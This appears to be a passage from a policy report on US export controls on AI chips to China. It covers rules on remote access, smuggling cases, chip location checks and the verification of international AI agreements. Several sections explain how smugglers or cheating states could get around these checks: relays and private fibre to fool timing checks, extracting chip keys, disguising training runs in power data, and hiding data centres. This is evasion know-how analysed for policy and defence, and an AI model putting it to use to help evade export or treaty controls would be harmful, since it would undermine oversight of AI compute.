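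A data centre exceeds the limit when its customers from these places can use a combined TPP of more than 12 million, equal to about 760 H200s or 200 B300s. With 760 H200s, a company would need more than twelve years to train the trillion-parameter model that 40,000 H200s could train in under three months, but it could adapt an existing model or serve a modest number of users. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds together data centres that work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a large training job among linked buildings. A Chinese company might still rent small amounts of computing power from many unconnected suppliers. That would be a poor way to train a frontier model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could work for answering users' questions, which separate data centres can do independently.

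If a data centre buys chips for Malaysian customers and later rents too many of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator then needs a licence. BIS will review applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users.

### Who has to check, and which countries need licences

Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must all perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from the countries concerned. The Associated Press reported a narrower duty, that data centres abroad must identify their end users. Under the wider duty, a data centre in Singapore that rents chips to a local company would have to find out whether that company's ultimate parent is in Beijing. This will be harder when a start-up founded in China has moved its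 headquarters abroad but kept its engineers and investors in China.

Another part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS said the risk of diversion in these countries was higher than normal. Companies with their headquarters or parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, which it must do monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor. Brazil and Indonesia are founding members of WAICO, and may now find China's complaints about technology barriers more convincing.

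Commerce also threatened import restrictions and further licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion. The same rule formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the government had never enforced.

### When the rule took effect

BIS announced the rule on 16 November. The Associated Press reported that it "took effect immediately", but the rule's text sets the effective date as the day of publication in the Federal Register, 19 November. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen that day.

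Data centres that were already giving Chinese customers more than the permitted amount have 90 days from then, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The requirement depends on where a data centre's customers have their headquarters, not on where the data centre is. Johnson instead said that the 90 days were for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, and that the affected data centres were in countries under arms embargoes.

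A centre that misses the deadline could "face future export restrictions", which would cut it off from new chips but would not disable the ones it already has. BIS will accept comments until 19 January and can still change the rule. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold to be a main subject of those comments, and calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

### China's response

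Beijing objected the day after the announcement. Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and an attempt to apply American law abroad, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). MOFCOM said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed. This is hard to confirm because the leaders' published results included no promise to leave chip controls unchanged.

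MOFCOM also threatened countermeasures, but only if the United States "insists on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). It did not specify the countermeasures or when they would begin. Xi was about to receive Trump in Shenzhen, and retaliating before then would have spoiled the summit. Waiting also preserved China's strongest option, its rare-earth controls, because the pause on them was due to end in January.

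China has acted on such threats before. It restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023, after the first American chip controls, and banned their export to the United States in December 2024, one day after Washington tightened the controls again. Its competition regulator also began investigating Nvidia that month.

### What is known about smuggling

Smugglers usually order servers through a company in a third country and then send them on to China with false papers. In October 2025, the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in a smuggling case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips that they had exported or tried to export. The Justice Department announced the case on 8 December, the same day that Trump offered to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

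The total number of smuggled chips is much less certain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The upper end would be enough for several frontier models, while the lower end would hardly matter. Policymakers need to know which is closer to the truth to make good enforcement policy.

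For years, Nvidia insisted that its most advanced chips were not being smuggled into China. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, abandoned that position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Gioino (2026) reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that he had made a similar admission two days earlier in a closed interview with House investigators. Huang blamed a supply chain in which chips pass through several companies before they reach the final user, and denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken the rules.

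### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, is the most prominent smuggling suspect. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Renting out chips in Malaysia was legal when Megaspeed did it, at least under the bureau's earlier opinions, but sending them to China without a licence would have been a crime. Large sales to a company with Chinese customers therefore do not prove smuggling.

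Huang testified that he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia then tried to inspect its shipments, many of which stayed in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installed them. He said Nvidia began to suspect that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. A refused inspection is a good reason for suspicion, but the unopened boxes could also have a less serious explanation, such as a project that was behind schedule.

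The case became a political scandal because Huang had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who, according to US officials, had contact with a Chinese intelligence agency. He said he had given her no sensitive information and did not believe she was a spy.

On 23 November, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. It cited "the significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of chips, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). BIS can list a company because of such a risk, without having to prove, as a prosecutor would, that the company broke the law. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that licence applications for the seven will face a presumption of denial.

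| Claim | Basis | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers have brought Nvidia chips into China | Guilty pleas in Texas; Huang's testimony | Established, but the quantity is unknown |
| Megaspeed sent chips to China | Suspicion of US officials | Unproven; the Justice Department is investigating, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
| Servers left Singapore under false declarations | Investigation by Singapore | Unproven; Singapore called the declarations "potential" violations |
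| Chips entered Malaysia and then left for another country | Investigation by Malaysia | Unproven |
| Megaspeed poses a significant risk of diversion | BIS decision of 23 November | Official finding about a risk, not about a past act |
| Nvidia knowingly allowed smuggling | Accusations by senators | Unproven; Huang denies it |

Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of having "repeatedly lied" to the public and to investors, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Huang's earlier denials were wrong, but whether he knew that at the time depends on what officials and his own staff had told him. A Republican senator has therefore asked for the letters that Commerce sent to Nvidia, according to Gioino. The committee has also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17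 December, as reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

### Ledger of concessions and restrictions

The talks mainly produced pauses, which either government can end when the truce expires. Washington acted alone on the H200 offer, the largest change in what Nvidia may sell to China, and on the remote-access rule. In the table, "dialogue" marks steps that a government or its officials linked to negotiations, and "unilateral" marks steps that one government decided on without negotiations.

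| Measure | Change | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| American ban on H20 sales, April 2025 | Eased from July 2025 through licences | Mixed: American officials linked it to the magnet deal, but Nvidia had also lobbied for it |
| American limits on chip-design software for China, May 2025 | Withdrawn in July 2025 | Dialogue: followed the London talks |
| American affiliates rule, September 2025 | Paused in November 2025; the published notice ran to 9 November 2026 | Dialogue: Busan |
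| American policy of refusing H200 licences | Conceded in part in January 2026; no sales by April | Unilateral |
| American AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Withdrawn; formal repeal in November 2026 | Unilateral |
| American rule on remote access, November 2026 | New restriction | Unilateral |
| American listing of Megaspeed, November 2026 | New restriction | Unilateral |
| Chinese rare-earth controls of October 2025 | Paused until 10 January 2027 | Dialogue: Busan and the September extension |
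| Chinese investigations of American chip companies | To be dropped, according to the White House | Dialogue: Busan |
| Chinese discouragement of H20 and H200 purchases | Eased in part in January 2026 through import approvals | Unilateral |
| Chinese countermeasures against the remote-access rule | Threatened on 17 November 2026 | Unilateral |

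## Chip back doors and location checks

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington promised to license the H20 for China again, the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. That May, American lawmakers had introduced a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips, and the CAC cited such proposals as one reason for its concern. The bill has since come close to becoming law, and Nvidia has begun to require location checks from some foreign customers.

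### The summons over the H20

The CAC asked Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting documents. It cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator also said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. This is weak evidence about the H20, because a company can have a technology without putting it in every product. The CAC did not describe a specific flaw that engineers elsewhere could look for.

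American policy gave Beijing some reason for suspicion. Eight days before the summons, the White House published an AI Action Plan that recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips. China's Ministry of State Security had just warned that foreign manufacturers could use back doors to turn on cameras and microphones or collect data. Of these risks, only data collection could apply to data-centre chips, which process their owners' data but have no cameras or microphones.

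Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no back doors and gave nobody a way to control them remotely. In August it published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, aimed as much at Washington as at Beijing. The company compared building in a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found flaws in the chip that outsiders could exploit.

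The CAC has no publicly known finding on whether the H20 contains a back door. A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, but it can lead to a formal cybersecurity review. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed such a review in May 2023, seven weeks after the review began, and some operators of critical infrastructure in China had to stop using its products. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 without publishing a verdict.

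Nvidia could not easily have proved that its chips had no back doors, because nobody can fully rule one out in a chip with tens of billions of transistors. The company could have shown Chinese inspectors its designs and code, but that would have exposed its most valuable secrets, and the inspectors would still have had to trust that the chips on sale matched the designs.

### Back doors, shut-offs and location checks

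The CAC treated tracking and remote shutdown as closely related risks, but a chip can have one without the other. Whether it has either depends largely on its firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and controls its basic functions.

| Function | What it does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Back door | Gives someone hidden access to the chip or its data | A concealed circuit, or hidden code in the firmware or other software; usually a network connection to send data out |
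| Remote shut-off | Stops or slows the chip | Firmware or a circuit that obeys an outside command, or that stops working unless it receives a new permit from time to time |
| Location check | Limits where the chip can be | A secret key unique to the chip, firmware that uses the key to sign replies, and servers in known places |

A hidden circuit is the hardest of these to find and impossible to remove after manufacture. Hidden code is easier to add or remove, because the manufacturer can change firmware after the sale. Disconnecting a data centre from the internet can block outside commands, but would not help if the chips needed regular permits to keep running.

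A location check requires the chip to answer an outside server, and probably requires a firmware update from the manufacturer. It doesn't need access to the owner's data or the power to stop the chip, but a Chinese customer who installs the update has to trust that it contains only the location check. The customer also has to trust later updates, because Nvidia's chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

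### Timing a chip's reply

The most widely discussed location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. It works in four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from a device holding that key.
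4. The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply, and calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

No signal can travel faster than light, and this one has to go to the chip and back. If *d* is the distance, *c* the speed of light (about 300,000 kilometres a second) and *t* the round-trip time, then

*d* ≤ *c* · *t* / 2.

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.005 / 2 = 750 kilometres away. It could be in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away, because light would need about 25 milliseconds for the round trip. To rule out the southern Chinese island of Hainan as well, the reply would have to arrive in less than about 13 milliseconds.

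Real signals take longer because light travels through ordinary optical fibre at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely follow the shortest route, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. These delays make the calculated limit larger than the true distance, so they can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. A reply after 60 milliseconds could come from Shanghai or from the building next door over a congested network, so a slow reply alone does not show where the chip is.

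A single server can only place the chip somewhere inside a circle, but several servers can narrow its location to the area where their circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a statistical method that uses past measurements from each server to estimate the chip's most likely location. The check has to be much more precise close to a border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within about one millisecond to rule out the chip being in China.

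Location checks would be cheap by the chip industry's standards. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and that a network of servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Engineers have already built a rudimentary location check for Nvidia's H100.

### Relays and private cables

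A smuggler might move a chip from Singapore to Shanghai and leave a small computer behind to forward each challenge to the chip for signing. The reply would still take at least 25 milliseconds, so a relay cannot defeat a strict time limit based on the speed of light.

A company that wanted to allow for slow networks might set a looser limit and accept any reply that reaches its Singapore server within 50 milliseconds. An ordinary fibre cable could carry a signal to Shanghai and back in as little as 38 milliseconds, so a smuggler with a fairly direct private line could pass the check. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre and fast connections can make a chip appear to be somewhere else. The statistical method is vulnerable to them too, because it assumes that signals travel at the usual speed of the internet.

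An attacker who took over one of the trusted servers could falsify the measurements. More servers near likely smuggling routes would make this harder, because the attacker would have to control several of them. The extra servers would also let the verifier set stricter limits.

### Stolen keys and chip fingerprints

A relay could sign the challenge itself, without contacting Shanghai, only if the smuggler had the chip's secret key. According to *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), Nvidia did not design its key protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. A smuggler might be able to extract the key with specialised laboratory equipment, such as focused ion beams and laser microscopes, but would have to repeat the work for every chip because each has its own key.

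Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead of keys. The chip's many processing units race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed serves as a fingerprint. The server gives different starting instructions each time, so a smuggler cannot replay an old answer. In a test on 24 rented H200s, the method identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time from a single run and every time from the better of two runs.

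These results are promising, but the sample was very small, and Tee and Happel had not yet shown whether a fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages, heats up or is moved. Timing may be a bigger problem, because each run took about 2.9 seconds, while a location check depends on differences of a few milliseconds. If a smuggler could make the calculation 1 per cent faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would be enough to hide the distance between Singapore and Shanghai. The fingerprint is therefore better for now at confirming which chip is responding than at measuring how far away it is.

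### How accurate are the checks in practice?

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested how well delays could be used to locate a computer with an AI chip in a commercial data centre. Of the 48 measuring points, 30 gave usable results. The best placed the machine only within a circle 3,168 kilometres in radius. The researchers then compared the measurements with 11 other data-centre sites around the world and correctly ruled out nine.

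That is enough to catch a false claim that a chip is on another continent, but not enough for Southeast Asia, because a circle of that size around Singapore would include Hong Kong and Guangzhou. A purpose-built network could be much more accurate, because its servers could be placed close to the data centres. The trial also showed why operators have to check the servers' own positions. One measuring point replied faster than was physically possible from its registered address, so the address was wrong.

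No one has published results from a large trial in which determined smugglers tried to deceive the system, so the accuracy figures apply mainly to owners who are not trying to cheat.

### Chips that do not answer

A chip can respond to a location check only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method does not work during shipping and storage, so it would not have given Nvidia much information about the Megaspeed chips that stayed in their boxes for months. A chip in a secret Chinese data centre with no outside connection would not respond either. A lack of response may be suspicious after a while, but the chip could also be broken, in storage or awaiting installation.

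Inspectors can visit a site to look for the chips, but a determined company can deceive them. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with a scheme to send chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men filled the racks with non-working replicas carrying copied serial numbers, and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection.

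Avellar and Grunewald also suggest picking chips at random and giving their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Compliance would be hard to fake if the chip were already in China. In one group of 1,056 chips that they cite, technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults, so occasional removals would not be a great burden. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a counterfeit.

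Even a perfect location check would not show the American government who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent an H200 in Malaysia and use it remotely while the chip stays at its approved location.

### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring program that customers could choose to install to track how their chips performed in different data centres. The program could also indicate which country the chips were in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters at the time but would not say whether the program could prevent smuggling.

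On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia made the program compulsory for some customers. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) reports that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, must use it to prove where their chips are. Nvidia also created the post of compliance chief, who will report to Huang and the board. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the program uses both signal delays and data from the servers, and covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a small share of the millions of AI chips Nvidia sells each year.

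The new requirement is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's August 2025 statement, which defended "optional software features, controlled by the user". A neocloud that wants Nvidia's chips can no longer refuse this feature. The feature is still not a kill switch, and Nvidia can fairly say that its customers know about it. To a Chinese regulator, however, the requirement is evidence that Nvidia can make an optional tool a condition of sale when Washington applies pressure.

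The requirement also weakens the industry's claim that location checks may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed legal requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Within three weeks, however, the company was demanding location checks from its own customers, which makes his account easier to believe.

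### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips that companies export to any foreign country or move within one. The mechanism would have to show whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to China or another country under an American arms embargo.

The most detailed recent version is the one that its main sponsor, the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, put forward in June 2026 for the annual defence bill. In Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the possible mechanisms include:

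- regular inspections or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements from an American company, or another that Commerce trusts, confirming that it still has all the chips
- location checks that measure the delay in a chip's reply to a trusted server
- other methods that give Commerce enough confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and customers, so the bill would not necessarily put a location check on every exported chip. Commerce could also keep a register of where each exported chip is and who uses it.

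The Commerce Department would have 210 days to assess the options and report to Congress, 270 days to propose rules, and a year to issue the final ones. If Trump signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the final rules might not be ready until the end of 2027. The department would also have to study possible improvements two years after the bill became law. It could waive the requirements if they placed too heavy a burden on American companies competing with foreign chipmakers and other conditions were met, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and figures justifying the decision.

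Sponsors weakened the bill during negotiations. The version the committee approved in March required checks "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version required them only as far as they were consistent with Commerce's recommendations, which gives the department more room to choose a weak mechanism. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticised the long deadlines and the word "periodic" for inspections. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can bring back illegally moved chips or hide that they are gone. The bill would let Commerce order surprise inspections but would not require it to.

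The public cost would be small. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill would require ten more employees at BIS and cost $12 million between 2026 and 2031. Ten people could write rules and process reports, but they could not inspect data centres around the world, so exporters, their customers and perhaps private auditors would do most of the checking.

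### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026).

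On 3 December, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the final package (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026, citing Politico). Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and that three bills would go into the package. The Chip Security Act is very probably one of them, since it was one of three bills under consideration in November.

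As of 4 December, the measure was not yet law. Congressional leaders had not released the final text of the defence bill, and both chambers still had to pass it before it could go to Trump. The negotiators could still change the deadlines, the waiver or the list of mechanisms.

### Beijing's objection and the American answer

China's objection to foreign control of equipment in its data centres applies to legally bought chips as well as smuggled ones. The June text covers chips exported to any foreign country, so Commerce could require checks on H200s that Chinese companies had bought with an American licence. BIS would already know the buyer's name from the licence application, but the checks would let it notice if the chips moved, for example from an online retailer to a military laboratory, or stopped responding to them.

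Signal delays could show that a chip was in eastern China, but not its street address or what it was calculating. Beijing's stronger argument is that once a chip responds to a foreign server and its owner has to install the manufacturer's updates, a later American government could demand more than the chip's location.

American lawmakers have addressed part of this in the bill. Nothing in it directs Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area), hardware changes, or anything that would seriously weaken a chip's cybersecurity. But these clauses limit only what this law tells Commerce to do. The same list preserves the department's other enforcement powers, and Congress could pass a stricter law later. A Chinese official could reasonably regard the clauses as a description of current American intentions, not a guarantee.

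Supporters also argue that tracking could make trade easier. The U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) states that better detection of smuggling could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more partners. That may appeal to Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, whose companies want chips that Washington hesitates to send. It offers less to China, whose purchases the United States limits because of who the buyer is, not because it might lose track of the chips. CBO also expected BIS to refuse more licences under the bill.

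Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States needed confidence that its chips would not reach the Chinese military, and spoke of winning an "AI Arms Race". Such language makes it harder to persuade Beijing that the checks are a neutral anti-smuggling measure.

### What official talks have done about the checks

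No public account of a meeting between the two governments mentions location checks or the alleged back doors in the H20. The CAC summoned Nvidia to answer its questions and did not put them to American officials. The White House's account of the Busan truce three months later covered Chinese investigations of American chip companies but not the summons. Trump spoke to Xi about Nvidia's chips in Beijing in May 2026, but neither government reported any understanding about their security.

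The talks that followed were even less likely to cover the subject, since the AI discussions in New York left out export controls, according to Greer. Neither government listed chip checks among the results of the Washington or Shenzhen summits.

The two governments have not agreed on any limit to what a location check may do, or on any way for China to inspect the firmware. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, Bessent will have less to offer Beijing on this subject, because he will not be able to promise that American chips will go untracked while the law requires the Commerce Department to write rules for tracking them.

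## Whether an AI agreement could be verified

The United States and China have so far made AI promises that need little verification, such as the incident channel. A limit on training powerful models would need far more, because a government that obeyed it could fall behind a rival that cheated. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare this problem to the prisoner's dilemma, as the Dutch defence minister did for limits on military AI. They write that better verification can make such deals possible, and give the example of advances in verifying missiles that preceded the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles.

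### Promises that need proof

Governments would have some reason of their own to keep a promise to send incident alerts. In a case like the Guangzhou bank's, Washington would want Beijing to know that the incident was an accident, even if nobody could punish it for staying silent. A limit on training creates the opposite incentive, because a country that cheats gains most when its rival obeys.

| Commitment | What a cheater gains | How a breach could come to light |
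|---|---|---|
| Sending alerts about serious AI incidents | Avoids embarrassment; hides security flaws | The victim traces the intrusion, or an employee talks; a near miss may never surface |
| Testing models before release | Saves time; keeps bad results secret | Outsiders can test a public model afterwards, but not one that a company or army uses only internally |
| Limiting large training runs | A more capable model than its rival's | Undeclared chips, electricity use, buildings or staff |
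| Barring autonomous weapons decisions | Faster reactions in battle | Leaks, captured records or an accident; almost nothing is visible from outside |

Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify rules for computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect only "limited" verifiability for rules on AI-enabled weapons even then, so the presidents' understanding about military decisions will probably still depend on trust.

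A promise to test models also requires someone to run the tests. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. In June 2026, the United States began setting up a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, but the process is voluntary and several agencies are competing to lead it.

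### A secret training run

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing matches its owner's description and that no large amount of computing has gone undeclared. Both checks need to be strong because a cheater will target the weaker one.

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more without joint approval. An AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what an H200 reaches in practice. The run would take

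10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. A country with a million such chips declares 950,000 of them. The 50,000 that it keeps secret can finish the run in about 58 days.

| Undeclared share of a million chips | Chips | Time to complete the run |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 58 days |
| 1% | 10,000 | 290 days |
| 0.4% | 4,000 | 2 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8 years |

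The accuracy needed in the chip count therefore depends on how long a cheater would wait for a training run to finish. A very slow run is pointless if a later one, with better chips and methods, would overtake it. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that the longest run worth starting is about four and a half months at today's rate of progress. To finish in that time, a cheater would need about 21,000 chips, so inspectors could miss 2 per cent of the fleet. A strict agreement that slowed progress would require a more accurate count, because the limit would rise to about two years and inspectors could miss only 0.4 per cent.

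Ordinary chip failures alone could exceed that margin. At the annual failure rate of 0.45 per cent that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a fleet of a million chips would lose 4,500 a year. Inspectors would have to see the failed chips too, because otherwise an owner could report working ones as scrap.

The margin also shrinks as fleets grow, because a run needs the same number of chips regardless of the fleet's size. In a fleet of 20 million, 4,000 chips are one in 5,000. Newer chips shrink the margin further, since about 1,600 B300s could do the work of those 4,000.

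### Counting chips

A chip register would record each chip's owner and location from the factory onwards. It is a practical starting point because few companies make the essential parts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI processors, three companies make the fast memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Inspectors at those factories could follow new chips, and location checks based on signal delay could help track them afterwards.

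Chips already sold are the main gap in verification. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Those chips probably belong to many owners, but a cheater would need only a few thousand.

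Counting the other side's chips would be harder for China than for the United States, because American production is far larger. Estimates from the Institute for Progress, which the Hudson Institute published in 2026, put that year's American production at 6.89 million B300-equivalents and Huawei's at between 62,000 and 160,000. A 1 per cent error in the American figure would be larger than the low estimate of Huawei's entire output. Washington would struggle to count smuggled chips, which neither the owner nor the Chinese government has a reason to declare.

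A chip register would show where a country's computing power is, and an enemy could use that to choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Companies would lose few technical secrets, since the register would not show what the chips were computing.

### Reading electricity meters

Data centres need power, so unexplained electricity use can reveal hidden chips. Parshall examined how a cheater might divide a training run among small sites of 16 H100s each. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues (2025), would let clusters up to that size go unregistered. Each site would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Utilities already find loads of this size. British Columbia's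 power company compared the electricity entering local lines with the total on customers' meters, and cut theft, much of it by cannabis growers, by more than 80 per cent.

A careful cheater would put the chips behind the meter of a factory or hospital that uses at least five times as much power. Parshall estimates that the United States has about 235,000 suitable hosts, and that a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 131 of them for two years. (The calculation assumes arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which roughly halves the number of chips in the example above.) If *k* of *N* sites hide chips and inspectors visit *n* at random, the chance that they miss every one is about

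(1 − *n*/*N*)*ᵏ*.

About 2,650 visits a year would reduce that chance to 5 per cent over the two years. That number is manageable, since American workplace safety officials make about 30,000 inspections a year. But a run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 13 hosts, and finding one of them would take about 24,000 visits a year.

These results depend on the meter readings being accurate. That is a fair assumption when a government is looking for a company that breaks its laws, but in a US-China agreement the suspect could be the government itself. It could falsify the readings or power a secret site with its own generators. Parshall leaves this possibility for later work.

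Foreign inspectors could install their own power meter at a known data centre. Training usually alternates between a burst of calculation and a pause in which the chips exchange results, about once a second, and this rhythm shows up in the power supply. Answering users' questions produces no such steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows the rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. It caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases.

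They then tried eight ways of hiding training from the detector. Only one defeated it, by varying the amount of work in each step enormously. This method concealed up to 73 per cent of five-minute samples, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs that used it. In small experiments, training an equally good model this way also took 93 to 267 per cent more compute.

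All the power data came from simulations, and other work whose power use rises and falls regularly can also trigger the detector. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises by generating many answers, may look more like ordinary use than the simulated training did. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how to tell how much computation took place, and describes this as an open question. A power meter has one great political advantage, which is that it shows how busy a data centre is without revealing the model or its training data.

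### Satellites and inspectors

Satellites can search a country for data centres without its permission, mainly by looking for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips needs about 10 megawatts and has cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

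Their estimate is less reassuring if the owner is trying to hide, because they could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At the speeds in the example, such a site could complete the forbidden run in 29 to 290 days. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) found that even the seabed could hold 100,000 H100-equivalents, but the constant repairs would be extremely difficult. Mines and excavated caverns would be much easier to maintain.

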